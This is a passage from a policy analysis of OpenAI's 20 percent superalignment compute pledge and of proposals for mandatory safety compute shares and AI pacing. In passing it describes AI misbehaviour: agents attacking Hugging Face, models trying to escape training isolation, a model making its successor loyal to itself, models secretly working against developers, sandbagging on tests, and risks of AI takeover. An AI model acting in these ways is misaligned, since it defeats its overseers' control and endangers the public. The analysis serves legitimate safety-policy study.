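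Tech Brew doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. If it's a percentage of OpenAI's stock of compute in July 2023, counted as 100 units, the team had 1 or 2 units. It would have had 5 units at 5 percent a year, or 20 with a constant 20 percent share. If it's a percentage of all the compute OpenAI had when the team was using its share, and that total had doubled to 200 units, 2 percent would be 4 units, still less than 5. The age of the hardware could lower the figure further. If the percentage counts chips, and the team's older chips did a third of the work of an average chip, 2 percent of the chips would supply about 0.7 percent of the compute.

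The number fits one reading of the pledge that Kahn's source gave as a possibility, a back-loaded schedule with 1 or 2 percent for the first three years. On that schedule, OpenAI wasn't behind. But OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute, which counts against this defence, since a company that was only waiting for the team to need more wouldn't keep refusing. The two investigations may share sources, so the *New Yorker* figure makes the *Fortune* account more precise but may not independently confirm it.

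After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. (A former employee's trial testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), puts the decision at the end of 2024, but Kahn was writing within days of the event and is probably right.) Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI described the change as folding the researchers into its broader research arm. Spreading alignment researchers across a company may help their methods reach its products, but it also meant that after May 2024 nobody could measure progress on the pledge from one team's budget.

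### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage would be.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety and that it continued to uphold this commitment. He added that it had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". In this passage he did not say how much compute this was or what percentage had been used so far.

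| | Announcement, July 2023 | Letter to senators, July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | AI safety |
| Who does the work | Mainly the Superalignment team, with help from many others | Safety efforts across the company |
| Period | Four years | "A multi-year period" |

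Kwon was largely right about the team. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentions the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so journalists understandably took the compute to be the team's. Further down, though, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute. Within weeks of the announcement, long before any dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another team might use much of it to scale up methods that his own had developed.

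The change from aligning superintelligence to AI safety is much harder to defend. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models safer and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Filan that practical alignment, part of that existing work and once half of his old team's job, had grown to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, across other teams. If those teams' compute counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met some of its promise with work it was going to do anyway.

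The involvement of other teams does not explain the refused requests either. Leike was responsible for OpenAI's research on this problem. If other teams had been using large amounts of compute for it, he would presumably have known, and his complaint about struggling for compute would be odd.

The letter did little to clarify what the 20 percent was a share of. The senators had asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without mentioning a date. Kwon's "had secured" refers to the compute OpenAI had already secured when it made the pledge, but only a reader who knows the history would notice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing resources over multiple years, which is the largest commitment in the earlier table and larger than the one OpenAI had made.

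### Records that would settle it

OpenAI could show that it is keeping the pledge without revealing anything about its research results. It would have to state how much compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, including compute on order, and how much of that it thinks the pledge requires it to use by July 2027. It would also need a record of the compute used since, broken down by purpose and team, with compute from older chips converted to a common measure.

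The division by purpose would probably decide the matter. Here is an invented record for the whole four years, for a company that started with 100 units and owes 20 unit-years:

| Use of compute | Unit-years | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment team | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other teams' research on aligning superintelligence | 6 | 7.5 |
| Safety training and testing of current models | 9 | 16.5 |
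| Monitoring of models in use | 20 | 36.5 |

If only work for the purpose stated in 2023 counts, the company has delivered 7.5 of the 20 unit-years it owed and broken its promise. If safety work on current models also counts, it comes close to 20. If monitoring counts too, it has delivered nearly double what it owed and could truthfully report "at least 20 percent". If it owes 80 unit-years, it falls short by any of these counts. A record like this would also test Kwon's claim about other teams, because a large number in the second row would mean that the Superalignment team's small budget was misleading.

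The size of the monitoring row is more realistic than it looks. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The match with the pledge's 20 percent is a coincidence, since OpenAI was describing the compute used to monitor its models and the pledge was for research. But if the company has grown to 1,000 units and monitors the work of only 100 of them, a 20 percent overhead takes another 20 units. In one year, monitoring would then use as much compute as the whole pledge under its smaller interpretations.

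In his letter, Kwon introduced the commitment as a way to further OpenAI's safety *research*, so even his broader version arguably excludes running monitors day to day. OpenAI hasn't said whether it counts that work toward the 20 percent.

### Wording that outsiders could check

The original wording made it hard to hold OpenAI to its pledge. OpenAI promised a percentage of an undisclosed amount of compute and didn't specify the unit. It set no deadline before the end of the four years, so critics couldn't show that it was behind schedule. It also named nobody to track how much compute it provided. Leike told Filan that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it failed to solve the alignment problem in four years, but he was talking about the research goal, not the compute.

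A pledge stated in GPU-hours would have avoided most of these problems. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips of one type in July 2023, running a fifth of them around the clock for four years would come to about 700 million GPU-hours. Using 5 percent of them each year instead would come to about 175 million. With either number, the team would have known how much compute it could ask for. If the pledge had also set a minimum for each year, the team's leaders could have known by the summer of 2024 whether OpenAI was keeping to the plan.

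OpenAI had an understandable reason not to publish such a number, since rivals could use it to work out how many chips the company had. It could have given the amount in confidence to an auditor, who would publish only the percentage delivered so far. The announcement would also have needed to say which work counts. OpenAI nearly did this when it separated the new effort from its work on ChatGPT.

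### The pledge in late 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any accounting of the pledge since its letter to the senators, or any figure for the share of its compute that now goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated its own share for one week in July 2026, so a rough figure is evidently possible.

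*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company changed its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings where they are used, inside or outside the company. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. OpenAI has also paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

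Some of this must use a good deal of compute. OpenAI has grown so much that it quite possibly now uses more compute for safety, broadly defined, than it promised in 2023. Even so, safety's share could be small today, and the problem named in the pledge could be getting very little compute. Altman's remarks to the *New Yorker* don't suggest that this problem has kept its old priority. He said only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew, and a company representative seemed confused by a request to interview researchers working on existential safety.

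Outsiders are getting a closer look at OpenAI, though mostly at its models. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, for example, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can get access to source code, training data and model checkpoints, and can talk to the researchers. They could learn a lot about how well the safety work is going without seeing how OpenAI allocates its compute.

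California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Leike made a similar accusation in 2024, but Bonta bases his on some 80 incidents in which he says OpenAI lost control of its systems. A court case can make internal records public, and compute budgets would be relevant to a claim about priorities.

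The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep the pledge. If its compute has grown tenfold, all its chips together could supply 20 unit-years in about a week and 80 unit-years in about a month.

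## Minimum safety shares proposed as regulation

OpenAI chose the wording of its pledge and decides what counts towards it. A law could take both decisions away from the companies. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for such a law in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. The group wrote it in response to the letter, and its rules are ones the United States could adopt on its own. One rule would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The group spent about a week on the proposal, calls it tentative, and gives the percentages as examples without deriving them.

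### From 5 percent to 25

The authors list four options, roughly from easiest to hardest, and the minimum shares are second. The first option is a temporary pause, which a government could impose by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The third restricts which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months ago. The fourth limits the risk each company may create. The authors want the government to pick either the minimum shares or the restriction on models, and work towards the risk limit from there.

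The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies managed to use it all for capability research. Auditors would then adjust the rules on what companies must publish until the compute produced safety research without much capability progress. The minimum would rise to something like 25 percent only after that. The proposal relies on publication on the grounds that a regulator probably could not reliably tell the two kinds of research apart. A company that did capability research on this compute would bear the whole cost and have to share the results with its rivals.

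In the first stage, with minimums of 70 and 5 percent, the hypothetical company would have 25 units left for capability research, down from 50. It already uses 5 units for safety, so it would have to publish more of that work but wouldn't have to do more of it until the safety minimum rises.

The authors want the government and companies to pilot a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent right away. They expect this pilot to have greater direct benefits than pilots of their other options, and they need it to work out the publication rules. The full shares would apply from around the Automated Coder milestone, when software engineering is fully automated. In August, team members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought strict pacing before then was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good.

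### What each minimum does

The two minimums have different effects, which are easiest to see by applying them one at a time.

| Rule at the invented company | Customers | Safety research | Capability research | Safety share of research compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 25 percent for safety, taken from customers | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| 25 percent for safety, taken from capability research | 45 | 25 | 30 | 45% |
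| 70 percent for customers, safety unchanged | 70 | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Both minimums | 70 | 25 | 5 | 83% |

The customer minimum slows capability research by cutting total research from 55 units to 30. It adds nothing to safety, and the company could even cut its safety work to keep more for capabilities. The safety minimum determines how the company divides the remaining 30 units. On its own, it needn't slow capability research at all if the compute for safety comes from customers. Gan's model is mainly about whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

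With both rules in force, the company can't take units for safety research from customers, who already have only their guaranteed 70, so every extra unit comes out of capability research. Raising the safety minimum from 5 to 25 percent then cuts capability research from 25 units to 5, a larger proportional cut than the customer minimum caused. Safety then gets 83 percent of the 30 research units, two and a half times the one third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for, although their figure was a share of spending.

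The shortage of safety researchers would make a fivefold increase in safety compute hard to use well. Companies could give some of the compute to outside nonprofits, but nonprofits might not be able to use that much.

The customer minimum has a loophole too. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from external inference. These conditions matter as much as the 70 percent, because without them some of the compute counted as customer service would still help improve the next model.

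### How much slower

The authors projected the effect with their own forecasting model, assuming the full shares apply from the Automated Coder onward. They also assume that safety research has some spillover to capability research, so the 5 percent left for capability research counts as 10 percent. The projected speed is therefore the same as under a 90 percent customer minimum with no safety minimum. The projection doesn't include any safety benefits from the safety research.

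The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress depends on compute. Counting the spillover, capability research at the invented company falls from 50 units to the equivalent of 10. In one of their examples, the authors suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the speed of progress were proportional to compute, a fivefold cut would stretch those 18 months to 90. If it went with the square root of compute, they would become 40. (Both are illustrations, not the AI Futures Project's estimates.)

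Some evidence, though from weaker models, suggests that compute matters this much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute with time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying compute by a given factor multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. This supports a link between training compute and capability, but it is weaker evidence about the compute used for experiments, or about a period when AI systems do most of the research.

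In November, Larsen and Dean published a rough estimate of the effect of a simpler rule, a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027. They estimate a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability they expect once AI systems do AI research. They add that this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

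A year is short compared with the uncertainty in this kind of model. In *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. That change alone, without any pacing, moved the forecast for AI that beats top experts back 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. Governments have more time than the AI Futures Project expects if the later date is right, but if the earlier one is, a cap that starts in January 2027 comes only months before the event it is supposed to delay.

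The November cap applies to any work that makes models more capable, including work that also makes them safer, so Larsen and Dean no longer need to assume a figure for spillover. In their example, the company from their hypothetical disclosure cuts capability research to 19 percent of its compute. Customers then get 51 percent, and safeguard classifiers and other research get 11 percent each. Research would total 30 percent of compute, and other research would make up 37 percent of that, up from 6 percent. If all of it were safety research, safety would exceed one third of research compute without any rule requiring that share.

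Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a waiting period. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect using the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean belong to the group that built the forecasting model, so the two estimates aren't independent. They suggest that limits on compute would delay superintelligence more than short waits would.

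### A share or a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be a better rule than a constant share. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work creates over a coming period, and companies would be forbidden to exceed the limit.

One reason is that a constant share slows progress at every level of capability, so most of the added time falls in the early stages, which already take longest. Suppose the 18 months after the Automated Coder consist of 12 months of moderate progress and 6 months of very fast progress. A rule that halves the speed throughout would add 12 months to the first part and 6 to the second. The authors would rather have the extra time in the second part, when the systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research.

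A minimum share also doesn't reward a company for choosing safer methods. Suppose its engineers catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A compute rule would let the company keep using that model as long as it kept to the required percentages, while a risk limit would require it to withdraw the model or show the assessors that the problem is under control. A risk limit could also make it worthwhile to use a less efficient kind of AI whose reasoning people can read.

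The authors illustrate the limit with numbers they describe as highly uncertain. They suppose that going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three frontier companies, they calculate that this averages roughly 1 percent risk per company per month.

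This fits only if the dangerous period stays short. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months have a total risk of about 42 percent, if the risks are independent. But 18 months is the length of the period at full speed, and pacing is meant to lengthen it. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, and the limit would have to be about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total to 40 percent. A regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or cap the total.

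Even a 1 percent monthly risk is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The paper compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the failure could mean human extinction. The paper still suggests that a company might find it very hard to stay below 1 percent, because its next training run could produce a far more capable model than expected.

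A share could also rise with capability, without anyone having to assess risk. An individual's post on LessWrong in November 2026 proposed a safety share of 25 percent by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It supports the number with the share of nuclear plant costs that goes to safety, and with an assumption that AI becomes twice as dangerous every 5 points. The nuclear comparison is weak because safety spending at a plant mostly pays for equipment, construction and procedures, which are more like monitoring AI models than doing research on them. Regulators also set requirements for the plant rather than a percentage of its cost, so the percentage results from the rules and can't show what they should be. The doubling rate is a guess, and the required share depends heavily on it. If the share had to double along with the danger, 25 percent at 205 points would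 imply 3 percent at 190 points and 100 percent at 215. With a doubling every 10 points, it would imply 9 percent at 190.

For practical reasons, the AI Futures Project proposes introducing the minimum shares before a risk limit. An auditor can count compute, but estimating risk takes judgement. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use a bad assessment to punish a company it disliked. The same percentage would apply to every frontier company, so favouritism would be easier to spot. The nonprofit METR publishes assessments of AI companies' risks but hasn't quantified them, so the estimates a regulator would need don't yet exist.

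The authors concede that a limit on near-term risk may give companies little reason to fund research whose benefits come only years later. A company could keep its risk below 1 percent a month by closely monitoring its models, without ever learning how to align a more capable one. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety could support that research, which is a reason to keep the minimum even after a risk limit exists. The authors allow for combining the minimum with their restriction on older models, but they don't explicitly discuss combining it with the risk limit.

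### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that proposed the $84 million budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would wait longer before moving any compute. Under its plan, the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its compute and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to spreading existing AI, for example by serving customers, or to research that makes further automation safer, including work on the models and on society's resilience to AI.

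IFP gives no percentages. Its plan, like Larsen and Dean's cap, guarantees no extra safety research, because a company could respond entirely by serving more customers. IFP's 23 recommendations to the US government are preparations, such as more disclosure by companies, better technology for checking what chips are doing, and tighter controls on chip exports.

Fist, Khan and colleagues are also less convinced that pacing is worthwhile. They write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if governments regulate badly. Those downsides include slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. They therefore favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. A 70–25–5 split fails that test because it would remove nine tenths of the invented company's capability research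 whether or not anything dangerous was happening. A 5 percent pilot comes much closer to passing it.

The AI Futures Project also ties its full shares to a milestone, so the two plans differ less on timing than they seem to. But it has chosen the milestone and the percentages in advance, while IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis. Later analysis can draw on better evidence but takes time, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have if progress stays exponential. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached its chosen milestone, companies may have passed more dangerous ones.

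New evidence has made waiting look riskier. IFP noted that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark results showed no recent speed-up in capability growth. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks. But if the finding is even roughly right, a government that hasn't yet chosen its thresholds is late in doing so.

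### Losing ground to China

The most common objection to any American minimum is that Chinese companies wouldn't have to follow it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

The AI Futures Project replies that the lead is partly an effect of American progress. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use methods discovered in the United States. The project puts the present lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a fast race might give China a more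 powerful system to steal.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion in more detail. It estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. ChinaTalk thinks restrictions on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

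The AI Futures Project's minimums could greatly reduce that margin. Suppose American companies have 1,600 units of compute and Chinese companies have 100, and both use half for capability research. The Americans then have 800 units for this research and the Chinese have 50. If the Americans could use only 5 percent for capability research, they would have 80 units. The project assumes that their published safety research would advance capability as much as another 80 units, but Chinese researchers could read it too. If they could use all of it, the Americans would have the equivalent of 160 units to China's 130, reducing their advantage from 16 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Under a 15 percent cap with nothing published, the Americans would have 240 units to China's 50.

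These are ratios of current effort, so they don't mean that China would catch up at once. American companies would keep their existing lead, and China would have fewer new American models to learn from. Chinese researchers might also be unable to use much of the published work. But the calculation shows that publication, which makes the safety minimum enforceable, puts a country at a disadvantage in a race. The authors partly recognise this, since they would let companies withhold code that reveals how their models are built, and they recommend publishing all AI research only under an international agreement.

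They estimate that pacing in the United States alone can gain "at most a year or so", which is about the delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap. Strict minimums that lasted much longer would have to cover China too, or the government would have to relax them.

### Responses

Companies have supported pacing in general while proposing other ways to do it. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts backed the employees' letter. Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei has proposed the waiting period. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has suggested pacing by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' figures. A company could satisfy either proposal without moving any compute to safety research.

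OpenAI's suggestion does address a weak point in the minimum shares. The government would adjust them as capabilities change, so it would need a way to measure capabilities. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies might make their models underperform on tests to avoid stricter shares, but it thinks auditors could probably catch them.

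The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing companies down. According to ChinaTalk, the president called the whole matter a conspiracy after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. According to thezvi's summary in *AI #179 Part 2*, the act doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below a particular level. The summary mentions no minimum share of compute for safety.

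The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader who commented on its post disagreed, arguing that no existing statute mentions compute allocation and that courts would probably reject an attempt to stretch emergency powers to cover it. The reader said that passing a new law, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years, or until 2030 to 2032 if the work began in August 2026. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Congress did so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, but a minimum share also needs auditors and definitions, which take longer to put in place than a law takes to pass. A voluntary pilot at 5 percent wouldn't need a new law and could start developing both.

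## How the right share could be calculated

Nobody who proposed a safety share calculated it from an estimate of what safety research achieves. Economists have begun to build models that could be used to calculate one, but mostly with assumed numbers.

### A toy formula

Suppose a company spends a share s of its research budget on safety and the rest, 1 − s, on capability, and the value of its research to society is

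value = s^a × (1 − s)^b

This formula is the author's own illustration and is not based on data. The exponents a and b are elasticities. If a is 0.2, raising safety spending by 1 percent raises the value by about 0.2 percent, and b works the same way for capability spending.

The best share is the one at which moving another dollar in either direction no longer helps. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives a/s = b/(1 − s), so

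best s = a / (a + b)

One third is therefore best only if b is twice a, meaning that capability spending has twice the elasticity of safety spending. The best share is half if a and b are equal, 25 percent if b is three times a, and 20 percent if b is four times a.

The ratio of the exponents determines the best share, but their size determines how much value a company loses by missing it. With a = 1 and b = 2, a company that spends 9 percent on safety gets half the value it would get at one third. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the best share is still one third, but a company that spends 9 percent loses only 7 percent of the value.

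The formula can also include spillover from safety research to capability. The AI Futures Project guesses that compute in safety research advances capability a fifth as much as the same compute in capability research. Capability then gets the equivalent of 1 − s + 0.2s, and when b is twice a, the best share rises from 33 to 42 percent, because each dollar moved to safety now reduces capability by less. Someone who thinks faster capability progress is dangerous would see spillover as a reason for caution instead. The formula can't represent that view, because more capability always adds value in it.

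The formula also leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. Under it, too little safety research makes the company's work somewhat less valuable, but the real worry is that a shortage could lead to losing everything. The formula ignores timing too, so safety research is worth the same whether it comes before or after a dangerous model. Finally, it assumes a single decision-maker who wants what is best for society, while real companies have rivals.

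### Why a company in a race would choose less

If a company's safety research prevents a disaster, its rivals and everyone else benefit, but the company alone pays for the research. Suppose the company counts only a third of the benefit and therefore acts as if a were a third of its true value. If b is twice the true value of a, the company will choose a safety share of 14 percent, although 33 percent would be best for society.

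*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

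Suppose three companies would each lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. By moving some compute from safety to speed, one of them can raise its expected winnings by $2 billion at its rivals' expense, while adding one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The extra risk costs it $1 billion, so it comes out $1 billion ahead. The other two have the same incentive and make the same move. Their gains cancel out, the risk is now three points higher, and each company is $3 billion worse off than if nobody had moved. People outside the industry also lose, but none of the companies took those losses into account.

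In the model, when enough companies are in the race, they keep going even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a company that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning could also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in AI, since a rule that binds every company would let them slow down without losing the race.

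In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner but don't always make it more dangerous. When there are only a few companies, each may use some of the extra resources for safety, and the risk can fall. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few companies, though it would reduce it in one with many.

There is also some evidence from an experiment with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game leaves out most of what is at stake in a real company, but the result is consistent with the worry that the share spent on safety will shrink fastest at companies that are losing.

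Markets also reward some safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that an unsafe release could also damage a developer's reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Market incentives are weaker still for a catastrophe that might leave no customers.

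It is harder to estimate how far a race pushes companies from the best choice. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing companies that take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. In the model, if every company had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety but could still race, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under the common rule, which limits capability research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

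By these numbers, limiting capability research does far more than requiring safety research. But the comparison makes the common rule look better than it is, because the companies' payoff leaves out what customers lose by waiting four more years. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose to put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, which means the speed of the race is an assumption of the model, not a prediction.

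The two race models differ in emphasis on how much one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Either way, rivals have to believe the commitment, which is hard when it is as vague as OpenAI's pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster. According to Gan, it finds that slowing down together is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

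### How much society should be willing to pay

Companies in a race will probably spend too little on safety, so it makes sense to start from what reducing the risk is worth to everyone. Jones (2025) does this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using the roughly $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, that sum comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year when spread over the period.

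That much would be justified only if the spending worked well. If it removed a fifth of the risk, it would be worth $20,000 per person, or about 1 percent of GDP a year. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

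These are amounts of money, and the share of research spending they represent depends on how much companies spend on capability research. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, 1 percent is $300 billion a year. If companies spent $600 billion on capability research, adding $300 billion for safety would make the safety share one third. If they spent $100 billion, the share would be 75 percent, even if the risk and the value of a life were the same.

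The total that companies spend on AI isn't a reliable guide to how much is worth spending. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a race in which firms commit more capital than the returns to society justify. If safety receives a fixed share of an inflated budget, its funding rises for reasons unrelated to the danger.

Much of the spending Jones considers might also go to things other than AI research. According to Gilson (2026), he worries that someone could use AI to make something like a supervirus, or that a superintelligent AI could wipe people out. Better vaccines and disease monitoring would help with the supervirus, but no AI company would count them in its research budget. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money in proportion to the chips companies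 buy, and someone else would decide where to spend it.

### A model of one company's compute

Gan's preprint on allocating compute, the source of the 50/5/45 split at the invented company, comes closer to calculating a share. He asks how a regulator should divide one company's compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without taking too much from customers or delaying development too long. Gan, the only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the results himself.

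The model has four main equations:

- x + s + i = 1
- pace of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε
- safety knowledge gained per month = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))
- hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

In the first, x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers.

The second gives the speed of capability progress. F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that beats top human experts. K is the company's total compute. φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better models help more with research. The exponent ε measures how strongly the speed responds to compute. With ε = 1/2, halving the research share cuts the speed to √½, or about 71 percent, of what it was.

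In the model, the company takes 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months if it halves the research share. If its compute stayed constant, the slower company would take about 25.5 months. But compute doubles every six months, so the slower company does more of its research with a larger stock of chips.

In the third equation, σ is the safety knowledge the company gains in a month when safety gets its usual 5 percent. This knowledge builds up into a stock, S. Each month at 5 percent lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent, and a full year lowers it by about 64 percent.

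Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, and it has two parts. The first, h(F), comes from using a model of a given capability and lasts as long as the company uses it. The second, k(F), comes from training a more capable model and depends on how much capability the company gains, not on how long the gain takes. Both rise with capability in the baseline, and safety knowledge reduces both by the factor e^(−S). The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

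Gan sets this probability to 75 percent at full speed. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale. The company takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and 3 more to cover the rest, so most of the hazard falls in the last 3 months.

### The share depends on what customers may lose

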